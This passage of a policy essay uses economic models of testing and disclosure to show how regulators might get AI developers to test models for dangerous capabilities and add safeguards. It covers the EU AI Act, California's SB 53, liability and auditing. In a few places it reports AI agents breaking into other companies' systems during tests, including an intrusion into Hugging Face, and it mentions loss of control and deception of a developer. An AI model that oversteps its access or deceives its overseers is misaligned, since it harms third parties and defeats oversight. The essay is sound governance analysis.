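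A developer can also add safeguards to a model it hasn't tested, while Chen's patient can't be treated without a positive test. At a burden of 0.60 this makes no difference to the example, because an untested model has only an even chance of being hazardous. But if the burden were 0.30, a developer that bore all the harm and believed the worst would rather add safeguards to an untested model than release it without them. A warning could then lead the developer to add safeguards without testing. The developer might also want to test, because a clean result would let it remove the safeguards.

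Threatening to tell the whole truth after a refusal would also be much less effective. A developer that refused the test could still use the truth to decide whether to add safeguards, so hearing it might be worth the distress.

### Results that only the developer sees

Chen's doctor can carry out her plan only because she sees whether the patient took the test and what the result was. An AI developer often runs its own tests and decides whom to tell.

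A frightened developer could therefore claim a bad result without running the test. At a share of 0.68, it would then hear the regulator's comforting message and still have the hope that comes from not knowing whether its own model is dangerous. The developer values this at 0.950, compared with 0.949 for testing. In practice, few companies would want to announce a dangerous capability they hadn't found, but the regulator would still need to see the test.

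A developer without dread could instead test in secret, claim that it had refused, and receive the whole truth that the regulator meant as a punishment. It would then know when it needed safeguards and adopt them, so the public would be better protected than under the comfort plan, although the regulator wouldn't know why.

In Choi and colleagues' model, an unsafe product brings the company only liability, so a company that finds a danger never releases the product. That makes private results less of a problem. In reality, a hazardous AI model could earn money for years before anyone misused it, and it might never be misused. A company that bears little of the harm could find the danger, say nothing, and release the AI model anyway.

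### One patient, many models

Chen's patient takes one test for one disease, but a developer has to decide whether to test every new model, and the developer remembers what the regulator told it last time.

This creates a problem for the comfort plan. At a share of 0.68, about 9% of developers with a bad result hear that the background risk is dire, and they adopt safeguards. If the risk is still dire when their next model is ready, they already know this, so the regulator has no uncertainty left to comfort them with. Testing the next model is worth 0.802 to them and refusing is worth 0.812, so they refuse.

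The refusal might not last. If one model had a dangerous capability, a more advanced one probably has it too, and a developer that expects bad news has less hope to lose by testing. In the example, it would test again once it thought the next model was more than about 71% likely to be hazardous. Background risk also changes as attackers learn and defenders fix their systems, so the regulator would have something new to disclose. But it couldn't simply repeat the plan with each model, as a doctor can with each new patient.

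### Comforting a developer that isn't afraid

Reassuring a developer that avoids tests for strategic reasons doesn't remove those reasons, and it makes the developer less likely to protect a hazardous model.

A developer with a share of 0.68 that feels no dread and can test for free will take the test under either plan. If the regulator promises the whole truth, the developer adopts safeguards whenever the model is hazardous and the background risk is dire. If the regulator uses the comfort plan, it reassures the developer in 57% of those cases, and the developer releases the model without safeguards. Overall, a hazardous model has about a 20% chance of causing serious harm under the comfort plan, compared with 9% under the honest plan.

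Suppose that a bad result also lowers the developer's payoff, perhaps because the developer has to publish it. Safeguards are worth using only when the risk is dire, in which case they raise the payoff by 0.68 × 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.046. If the regulator promises to tell the truth after the test, this gain averages 0.009 per bad result. Under the comfort plan it averages only 0.004, because the developer often doesn't learn that it needs safeguards. So if a bad result lowers the payoff by 0.006, the developer will test if it is promised the truth, but not under the comfort plan. The regulator would do better still to disclose a dire risk before the test, since the developer would then test even if a bad result lowered its payoff by up to 0.046.

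A regulator may not know whether a developer avoids testing out of dread. If the test is free and a bad result has no extra cost, the comfort plan protects 43% of hazardous models in a dire world whether or not the developer feels dread. Honesty protects all of them if the developer feels no dread, but none if it does. Honesty is therefore better unless the regulator thinks the probability that dread is the motive is above 57%. Any extra cost of a bad result raises this threshold, because it makes the comfort plan less effective.

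These numbers are for a developer in the narrow range where comfort can work. The known cases of unpublished results look more like strategy or ordinary secrecy than dread, so a regulator with no better evidence about a particular company should disclose what it knows about background risk before the company decides whether to test. If the company bears too little of the harm, neither disclosure nor comfort will be enough to make it adopt safeguards.

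## Does a regulator know enough to persuade, and could it keep its promise?

A regulator can use information to persuade a developer only if it controls something the developer cares about but doesn't know. In the clinic analogy, this would be the background risk.

The regulator doesn't need to know how high that risk is. Chen notes that the doctor could control a procedure whose messages depend on the truth, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can order a forensic test without knowing what it will show. A regulator could ask an intelligence agency to assess the threat and decide beforehand who will be told what, but this requires someone who can assess the threat well.

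### How reliable the information has to be

Chen's procedure can reveal the exact truth, but a threat assessment can be wrong. Suppose the regulator gives a developer its honest assessment before the test and has nothing to add afterwards. The developer starts out 80% sure that the background risk is low, and knows that the assessment is equally reliable whether the risk is low or dire. The table shows how often such assessments must be right for a "dire" one to persuade the developer to test its model and add safeguards if the result is bad. The other numbers come from the earlier developer example.

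| Burden of safeguards | Share of harm borne | How often assessments must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 72% |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 97% |

A regulator can persuade a developer with fairly unreliable information if safeguards are cheap, but if they are expensive, the developer has to be almost certain of the danger. Few analysts could honestly claim to be right about attackers 97% of the time.

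### What governments can offer

A government could have four kinds of information that a developer lacks, at least in part.

| Information | What a developer could learn from it | What the developer already has |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence about attackers | Who wants to use AI in an attack, and what they still need | Signs of misuse on its own service |
| Secret weapons knowledge | Which of a model's answers would remove a real obstacle | Very little |
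| Test results from several developers | How often similar models are dangerous, and which safeguards fail | Its own results and whatever rivals publish |
| Reports of incidents and software flaws | How quickly attackers find weaknesses and defenders repair them | Its own incidents and the public ones |

Britain has published the clearest example of pooled test results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes as the institute's first public overview, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. By late 2025, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from about 10% in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, and in 2026 the institute found that the pace had increased.

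These results mostly concern what models can do, and only indirectly how dangerous the world is. They would change a developer's estimate of how likely its own untested model is to be hazardous, an estimate that Chen's doctor cannot influence before the test. This could be more useful to a regulator than news about background risk. In the earlier example, the developer that bears 68% of the harm would stop refusing to test once it thought its model was more than about 71% likely to be hazardous. If a regulator could truthfully show that nearly every comparable model had turned out to be dangerous, the developer would have little hope left to protect, and the regulator wouldn't need to comfort it.

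Some of the institute's other findings might discourage a developer from adding safeguards. The testers got past the safeguards on every system they tried, although the expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. They also cited outside estimates that openly downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. A developer might conclude that its safeguards would delay an attacker by a few months at most. A regulator that promises to be honest has to disclose discouraging findings like these too.

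The institute chose not to compare developers and withheld the details of its most dangerous tests, so a company can't tell from the published results how its own model ranks. Before publishing, the institute had shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, so the companies it tested probably already knew their own scores. That leaves their rivals' detailed results, which a regulator could offer them in private.

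The American government may have better information about attackers, but has made much vaguer promises about sharing it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to create classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. It had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, decide which models are advanced enough to be covered. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Agencies completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, and officials briefed selected companies three days later. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies.

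An agency that knows what attackers are planning and has tested several companies' models could judge the danger of a release better than any one developer. A senior NSA official wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

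However, the order promises only that officials will share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which allows them to share nothing. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official who announced the finished framework did not immediately explain how it would report results or what it would measure. Companies in the briefings may have learned more, but a promise of useful information can't persuade the others if they don't know about it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that deciding whether to join the programme would be complicated for companies that hadn't seen its terms.

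### Do developers know more than governments?

Developers know more about their own models than outsiders do. They see the training, the internal tests and what users ask for, while outside scientists face what Cotra calls a "massive information asymmetry". After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research could reconstruct the attack only because OpenAI invited them in. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) recounts that they worked from about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions and found that roughly 700 agents had taken part. Government intelligence about hackers would not have revealed this.

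A developer knows much less about attackers who use other companies' models, or who haven't started using AI yet. It also learns little from its competitors. Cotra explains that companies find it very hard, socially and legally, to share details privately, so they mostly learn about each other's work from what they publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that by early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during tests. A regulator that received prompt reports from all three could have seen the pattern before any of them did.

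So the objection that developers know more than regulators is right about capabilities and much weaker about background risk. But a government's advantage depends partly on the companies it wants to persuade. If developers don't test their models or report incidents, the regulator has fewer results to pool and less to offer the next company. The regulator also loses some of its advantage whenever it publishes what it knows, because it can't later promise that information as a reward.

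The developer also has to believe that the regulator has this advantage. An official who says the evidence is alarming but secret may sound just like one who has no evidence. The government could let a few of the developer's security-cleared employees check the accuracy of a sample of its past assessments. This would also give the developer some idea of whether the regulator can meet the standards in the first table.

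### What could hold a regulator to a comforting promise

To comfort a frightened developer, a regulator would have to send a reassuring message in some cases where it knows that the model is hazardous and the background risk is dire. For the developer that bears 68% of the harm, it would have to do this in 57% of those cases. The developer knows that any official who cares about public safety would rather warn it.

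The regulator might keep its word to protect its reputation. Suppose it faces a series of new models, each with a freshly drawn background risk, and developers never trust it again if it breaks its promise. Breaking the promise once prevents a serious harm with probability 0.95. Keeping it preserves the benefit of the plan for future models, which is much smaller for each one:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.43 × 0.95 ≈ 0.04.

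Given the chances that the next model is hazardous, that the risk is dire, that the plan leads to safeguards, and that the safeguards work, the regulator would gain by keeping quiet only if it expected at least 24 more models. That isn't impossible, since Protect Democracy notes that leading developers had been releasing new models every few weeks or months. But in this calculation, a harm several years from now counts as much as one today, and a politician facing an imminent attack probably wouldn't weigh them equally.

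Developers would also struggle to tell whether the regulator was keeping its promise. Under the comfort plan, the regulator should respond to about 9% of bad results with the news that the background risk is dire, compared with 20% if it secretly told everyone the truth. An observer would need to see around 50 bad results to distinguish the two with reasonable confidence, so a developer that received that news couldn't tell whether the regulator had cheated or followed the announced plan.

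A published protocol and an outside auditor would help, because the auditor could check each message against the protocol and the secret assessment. The government could also give the job to an independent body legally required to follow the protocol, even when departing from it would prevent harm. Or it could use Chen's procedure literally. An intelligence agency would feed its assessment into a sealed system that chose the message, and the regulator would never see the assessment. The regulator then couldn't break the protocol by warning a developer, but it also couldn't warn anyone in an emergency.

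Congress or a parliament could write the plan into law, which would be stronger than an executive order. The June order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. But a statute may also lapse. The legal protections under which American companies share information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Congress later extended them, most recently to 30 September 2026. An official acknowledged that without a further extension, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, GOLD EAGLE, would be "fundamentally challenged".

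### What could break the promise

A government can abandon a disclosure policy without an election or a new law. CAISI used to publish evaluations, including research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In June, Trump administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, from the president's own party, objected in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). These officials stopped disclosure, whereas a regulator would break a promise of comfort by disclosing too much. But developers would have the same reason to doubt either policy, since a new instruction can end it.

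A developer may also fear the government's actions more than its statements. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary's letter expressed fear that countries like China and Russia could use the models for intelligence and cyberattacks. Anthropic, which had 90 minutes to comply according to Protect Democracy, shut off access for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. These accounts don't show that a test result prompted the order. Still, a gentle message from a government with that power would hardly reassure a company that had just found a dangerous capability.

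Leaks would gradually undermine the plan. Suppose the regulator promises the developer in the example that it will say nothing after a bad result, but the truth about background risk might leak anyway. Once the developer thinks a leak is more than about 35% likely, it prefers not to test. This is a realistic worry. The White House declined to comment, but people familiar with the August briefing told Axios that officials had discussed open-source models and that Nvidia's staff had attended.

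Freedom-of-information law has been less of a threat to secrecy so far. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework's text and terms on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It asked only for unclassified material. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The law has exemptions, so the refusal may not have broken the agreement. But a regulator that classifies everything about a comfort plan can keep the dire news secret only by giving up developers' trust, because they can't check that it is following the plan.

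A duty to warn the public would be a more basic obstacle. If the law requires officials to alert people to a serious danger, they can't also promise to keep a developer calm about it. A government could exempt the comfort plan from this duty, but it would have to explain to hospitals and power companies why it chose not to warn them of a likely attack.

### The people who haven't agreed to the risk

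Chen's patient bears the risk of a reassuring message himself, but if a reassured developer releases a hazardous model, many of the victims will be strangers who never agreed to the arrangement.

The strongest defence of the comfort plan is that these strangers are still safer with it. Take 100 hazardous models from developers that bear 68% of the harm and dread the test result. The background risk is low for 80 of the models and dire for 20. If nobody tests, 28 models cause serious harm, including all 20 in the dire cases. Under the comfort plan, about 20 do. The regulator wrongly reassures developers about some of those 20, but without the plan those models would have been released without protection anyway. Someone who didn't know which model might hurt her would therefore choose the plan over doing nothing.

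This argument holds only if the sole alternative is to do nothing. A regulator that can require a test, or get one by making safeguards cheaper, doesn't need to reassure anyone falsely. If the developers were willing to test all along, the comfort plan would cause about 11 disasters that honesty would have prevented.

The defence also treats the plan as a single choice made in advance, when nobody knows which models are hazardous. But the official who carries it out knows that a particular model is hazardous, believes that an attack will follow, and could probably stop it by telling the developer the truth. A supporter can answer that she has this opportunity only because the developer trusted her to stay quiet. That explains why she might make the promise, but it is much less clear why the future victims, who didn't ask for it, should be harmed so that she can keep it.

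The comfort plan would also keep information from people who could use it to protect themselves. If the regulator knows that attackers are ready to use AI against hospitals, it can't warn the hospitals to prepare without the developers finding out too. This is less of a problem in the clinic, where one patient's prognosis is of little use to his neighbours. The calculation above leaves out the benefit of warning defenders. If warned defenders could prevent more than about 40% of the harm in the dire cases, a public warning would do more good than the comfort plan, even if it persuaded no developers to test.

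A legislature could give some consent on the public's behalf, though not for people in other countries, who might be among the victims. Lawmakers could debate the plan's rules openly, since the plan doesn't depend on hiding them; Chen's patient knows the rules too. But people who knew the rules might doubt the regulator whenever it said a danger was small, even when it was right.

Despite these objections, the comfort plan might be the least bad option if a regulator had strong evidence of dread, no power to require a test, and a secret that defenders couldn't use. But a regulator would rarely meet all three conditions, and the plan works only for developers in a narrow range.

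### A plan that misleads nobody

A regulator could use the order of disclosure without giving anyone a misleading message:

1. It publishes the rules, including which tests count, what developers will receive, when they will receive it, and who will see their results.
2. Twice a year, an independent panel publishes its honest assessment of background risk, leaving out details that would help attackers. If the risk is dire, developers find out before they decide whether to test.
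3. A developer that chooses to test does so with an outside evaluator present, so that it can't claim a result it doesn't have.
4. Within two weeks, whatever the result, its security-cleared staff receive a detailed briefing on what attackers still need, how comparable models scored, and which safeguards have worked against the abilities the test found. The regulator doesn't name the other developers.
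5. If the regulator learns of a specific, urgent danger, it warns everyone who can help prevent it, including developers that haven't tested.

Like warning-in-advance, the plan gives the bad news before the test. Chen finds that warning-in-advance is also the best plan for a patient who feels no dread but finds the test burdensome, if any plan can persuade him, so this order suits a developer that has practical reasons for not testing. The plan adds a briefing after the test, whereas under warning-in-advance the doctor says nothing more at that point. The briefing covers more than background risk, including which safeguards work, so it gives the developer a practical reason to test.

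The plan gives up the extra warnings that Chen's doctor gives to some patients with a good prospect, which raised the average chance of health by only half a percentage point in the patient example. It also gives up the threat to tell the whole truth to anyone who refuses, because every developer hears the general assessment anyway. The biggest loss is committed comfort. Without it, a developer that is afraid enough of a bad result still won't test.

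The briefings might reach some of these developers by reducing the burden of safeguards. A company that knows which attackers to worry about and which protections stop them can skip the other protections. The developer that bears 68% of the harm refuses to test when safeguards carry a burden of 0.60. If it expected the briefing to reduce that to 0.57, a warning that the background risk was dire would be enough to make it test. All the hazardous models in dire cases would then get safeguards, compared with 43% under the comfort plan. This is more than persuasion, because the briefing reduces the burden itself as well as changing the developer's beliefs.

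The regulator would also find this promise easier to keep. Once a developer has tested, the regulator wants to brief it, because the briefing helps protect the public. It would also be tempted to brief companies that refused to test, because they can add safeguards too, but developers would then have less reason to test. The best solution is to build the most useful part of the briefing around the developer's own results, which the regulator couldn't do for a company that hadn't tested.

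The American framework already offers developers confidentiality and a period of government access before release. To turn it into a plan like this, the government would have to publish the terms and replace "as appropriate" with a list of what developers will receive and a deadline. It could still keep the tests secret.

None of this guarantees that developers will act on what they learn. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026, examined 179 findings of significant risk by outside evaluators. For 86% of them, it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so. Before giving a developer its next briefing, the regulator could ask for a written account of what the developer did about its last bad result.

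## Would a legal duty or a different kind of test work better than persuasion?

A regulator that relies on persuasion has to guess why a developer isn't testing, because reassurance might help with a frightened company but backfires with one that is avoiding the test strategically. A law that requires testing applies to both. But if the law only requires companies to publish what they find, it can discourage them from testing, as Polinsky and Shavell showed. The AI laws of Europe and California differ on whether they require the test itself.

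### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act requires testing. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Companies must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods and have testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that the tests should come before the model first goes on the market. The company may run them itself or bring in outsiders.

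Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which is much more detailed. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* (2025) promise to assess a model's risks fully at least before it goes on the market, and to run lighter tests at set points throughout its life, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. If they judge the risks unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. The code suggests human uplift trials but doesn't require them.

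A company could meet a duty to test by running a weak test, so the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also covers how hard testers must try. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises, testers must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, for example by giving it software tools, extra training or more computing power per answer. Under the code, outsiders must also evaluate the model unless the company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption has the same weakness as relying on an old uplift trial, because small differences between models can add up.

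Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to run its own tests. Under *Article 92*, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A company that refuses access faces a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the company's own staff have, and make the company turn off logging that would show it how the testers work. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation.

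These powers have gaps. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't cover models used for research or development before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Act didn't apply to models like those that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

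California's SB 53 is closer to a disclosure law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it checks its models for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When a developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

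SB 53 doesn't specify which tests to run, how thorough they must be, or what result should stop a release. A developer has to test only as much as it promises in its own framework, and it can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. But the law does cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, which the EU Act mostly leaves out.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. It argues that companies have much of the relevant expertise and that legislators who act too early may lock in tests that don't work, so the law should first produce evidence that governments can check. That is a good reason not to specify test methods in law, but a weaker reason not to specify how much testing companies must do, because a company that avoids tests produces little evidence to check.

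SB 53 also has a provision that could reward ignorance. It forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that hadn't looked for dangers might claim in good faith that its model was safe, but it could hardly do so after finding one. A court could still find the claim unreasonable if the company had skipped a cheap and obvious test.

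| Rule | Does it compel testing? | Who learns the results? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, particularly before a model goes on the market | The company, and the Commission if it investigates |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign, with standards for effort and outside evaluators | The AI Office receives a report, and the public gets a summary where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | Only as far as the company's own framework does | The public gets a summary for released models, and the state gets a confidential one for internal use |

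### How large a penalty would it take?

A fairly small penalty can overcome dread. Take the developer from the earlier example that bears 68% of the harm and faces a burden of 0.60 from safeguards. If the regulator honestly tells it that the background risk is dire, testing is worth 0.802 to it and refusing is worth 0.812. With f for the penalty it expects for refusing, it will test once

√(0.66 − f) ≤ 0.802,

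which requires f to be about 0.016. If the regulator catches only half of the companies that skip the test, the penalty has to be twice that, which is still far less than the burden of safeguards.

This developer adopts safeguards after a bad result without further pressure. When the background risk is dire, the penalty and the honest warning therefore lead to safeguards on every hazardous model, compared with 43% of them under the comfort plan, and the regulator doesn't have to mislead anyone.

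A developer that bears only 30% of the harm would test if the penalty for not testing were about 0.007. But if the test showed that the model was hazardous, the developer would still release it without safeguards, because they would save it only 0.285, too little to justify using them. For developers like this, a duty to test has to come with a duty to act on the result. The EU code includes a duty to act, though each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. SB 53 requires a company to follow whatever written commitments it has made.

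A regulator could combine the two duties in a single rule that requires safeguards on any model that hasn't passed a test. Refusing would then be worth only 0.619 to the developer that bears 68% of the harm, because it would have to pay for safeguards that its model might not need. Testing would still be worth 0.802, because an even chance of avoiding that expense makes up for a good deal of fear.

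But compulsory tests can be wasteful. In the earlier example of firms that test their products for harm, forcing all of them to test and publish would reduce the average benefit to society from 14.5 to 9.5. Each test is worth 6 to society, but a third of the firms would have to spend 7 on it and another third 20. The case for compulsion is stronger when a missed danger would hurt many people besides the customers, but a regulator would still do better to require a few informative tests than every possible one.

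### When the company couldn't pay for the harm

Liability could give developers a reason to test without a regulator having to choose the tests. Under strict liability, a company owes damages for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it can't reduce what it owes by staying ignorant. If the company could pay for all of the harm, it would gain as much as society does from learning about the danger.

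Requate, Friehe and Sengupta (2023) study a company's incentive to learn about a risk when the company may not have enough money to compensate victims. In an example with invented numbers, an AI model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the company releases it without safeguards, it has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Safeguards would cost $3 billion and prevent that harm.

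A company that could pay the whole $100 billion would expect to lose 0.2 × 0.1 × $100 billion, or $2 billion, by releasing the model untested. If it tested first and added safeguards only when it needed them, it would expect to spend 0.2 × $3 billion, or $0.6 billion. The test is therefore worth $1.4 billion to the company, the same as to society. For a company with less money, A billion dollars, the test is worth

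0.2 × (0.1A − 3)

billion dollars, or nothing if that figure is negative.

| Company's assets | Expected payout if it doesn't test | Value of the test to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| $60 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $40 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $30 billion | $0.6 billion | Nothing |

A company that can pay only 40% of what it might owe has a seventh of the incentive to test that it would have if it could pay in full. At 30% it has no incentive, because it would release the model without safeguards even if a test showed it was dangerous. A high share price doesn't solve the problem, since the disaster that led to the claims could also make the shares worthless.

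*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two remedies. The government can allow only companies with enough assets to do something risky, or it can require every company that does it to buy insurance. An asset minimum might exclude companies whose work would be worth the risk. In the example, it would exclude a careful developer with $60 billion as well as a reckless one.

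Insurance helps only if the insurer can check for tests and safeguards. It can then charge $2 billion to insure an untested model and almost nothing for one that has passed a test or has safeguards, which makes the test worth $1.4 billion even to a company with $60 billion. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge careful and careless companies the same, and the test saves the company nothing. The company would then have less reason to test than if it were uninsured, because the insurer would pay for the disaster. The insurer would also have to be able to pay $100 billion itself.

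Liability and honest disclosure can work together for a frightened developer. An honest warning fails to persuade a developer to test if it bears 68% of the harm but succeeds if it bears 72%, so a modest increase in liability could make false comfort unnecessary. The same increase would do much less for a company that bears 10%. Victims would also have to prove which model had helped their attacker, which might be impossible.

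### Outside auditors

Regulators, insurers and courts all need someone to check what a company did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside auditors with access to confidential records, staff and models. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor who tested only the released model could miss a decision not to run an earlier test.

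The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they have more access and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

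So for now, an auditor could probably confirm that a company ran the tests in its records, but couldn't rule out that it had run others and hidden them. Even an accurate audit can go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

An auditor who depends on the company for work also has a reason to be lenient. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It would also standardise contracts so that companies couldn't shop around for a favourable auditor, and set up a body to oversee auditors.

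If audits are voluntary, a company that fears what one would find can decline it, just as Chen's fear-avoidant patient stays away from the doctor. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts and requiring government vendors to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. These incentives would influence companies that want the contracts, but would do little about those that give their models away or sell only to private customers.

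### Telling only the regulator

If a company reports a danger only to the regulator, it needn't worry about alarming customers or informing rivals. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish shortened audit reports while their boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full ones. California's SB 53 already has such a channel. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

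A company may still have a strategic reason to avoid testing even if only the Commission sees the results, because the Commission can block its model. Confidential reporting also fails if the rules leave out important events. SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in might not have counted unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that substantially raised the risk of catastrophe.

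For two decades from 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let makers of certain medical devices report deaths, injuries and malfunctions confidentially, in quarterly summaries that didn't appear in its public database. Kao and Cunningham write in an August 2025 draft of their study that many doctors and safety experts didn't know about the programme, and neither did a former deputy commissioner of the FDA. When journalists exposed the programme in 2019, it held 6 million reports on 102 kinds of device, while the public database held 9 million on more than 4,000 kinds.

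The secrecy was bad for patients because sales staff could leave out the hidden reports and make a device seem safer than it was. But publishing the reports led to the 17% fall in innovation described earlier, which Kao and Cunningham measured by comparing markets with and without hidden reports. The fall came with the full release in June 2019, not earlier, when companies began losing the ability to hide their own reports. This supports the view that companies were reacting mostly to news about competitors. The fall was smaller in markets without close substitutes, and the new devices that did appear were safer and of higher quality.

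Some of the results changed between versions of the study. The 2025 draft put the fall at 19% and described the new devices as more novel, while the 2026 version describes them as more incremental. Both versions found them safer. The study shows that publishing dangers can change what a whole industry builds, which could also happen in AI, where developers' models are often close substitutes for one another. But because it measures new devices, for example through applications for approval, and not how many tests companies ran, it doesn't show that publication makes companies avoid learning about their products.

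California's confidential quarterly summaries could end up like the FDA's if nobody uses them. From 2027, the state must publish an annual report on safety incidents with the companies' names removed, but that requirement doesn't cover the summaries. If the state also published combined findings from the summaries, hospitals and software makers could prepare for common dangers without learning which company had found them.

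### A test that leaves some hope

So far we have treated the test as fixed. Schweizer and Szech (2016), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, ask what test an anxious person would want if a doctor could design one for her. They find that she would often want a precise good result and a vague bad one.

They illustrate it with a test of whether you will survive some number of years, when your chance is 50%. If you will survive, the test shows this 30% of the time. In every other case, it gives the same vague result. So you have a 15% chance of learning that you will certainly survive. Otherwise, your estimated chance of survival falls from 50% to about 41%, which is disappointing but leaves a lot of hope.

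A laboratory could make such a test for Huntington's disease by mixing blood from two people who each have an even chance of carrying the gene. If the mixture tests negative, neither person carries the gene. If it tests positive, at least one of them does, and each still has a one in three chance of not carrying it.

To find the best test, Schweizer and Szech give the patient two concerns. With b for her belief that she is healthy, she gets anticipatory utility U(b), and she also has to plan her life. If she plans as though her chance of health were b, her average loss from planning wrongly is b(1 − b) in their main example. The loss is greatest when she is completely unsure and zero when she knows the answer. Suppose her feelings follow the square-root curve and count a little more than twice as much as her plans:

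V(b) = 9√b − 4b(1 − b).

If she starts with an even chance of being healthy, having no test is worth 5.36 to her and a complete test only 4.50, so she would refuse the complete test. The best test is worth 5.50. If 120 people like her took it, 60 healthy and 60 not, 40 of the healthy ones would learn that they are certainly healthy. The other 80 people would get the vague result and still have a one in four chance of being healthy.

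This kind of test works because very bad news would do the patient the most emotional harm, while good news is of most practical use when it removes her last doubts. A patient who starts out very pessimistic would prefer no test at all. Schweizer and Szech find that the same kind of test can also suit people who put extra weight on certainty, even if they have no practical use for the result. A doctor doesn't need to measure a patient's fear precisely, because the patient can be offered a few tests to choose from, such as ones that identify a quarter, half or three quarters of healthy people.

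Their doctor wants whatever the patient wants. Chen gives a doctor who cares only about health the same power to design the diagnosis, and the best test can turn out the other way round. The patient now knows how he would fare untreated, and the doctor decides how much the test reveals about whether he is sick. With α for his initial chance of being well, x for his belief after the better message and y for his belief after the worse one, she maximises the chance that he is sick and gets treatment,

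(x − α)(1 − y)/(x − y),

while making sure that he still prefers the test to refusing it.

The fear-avoidant man described earlier faces a burden of 0.80 from treatment, has an even chance of being well, and knows that his prospect without treatment is dire. He refuses a complete test because it is worth 0.694 to him, compared with 0.707 for no test. The best test he will accept has x ≈ 0.73 and y = 0. Of 100 men like him, 50 are sick. About 32 of those learn for certain that they are sick, and they accept treatment. The other 68 hear that they are probably well, but 18 of them are sick and get no treatment.

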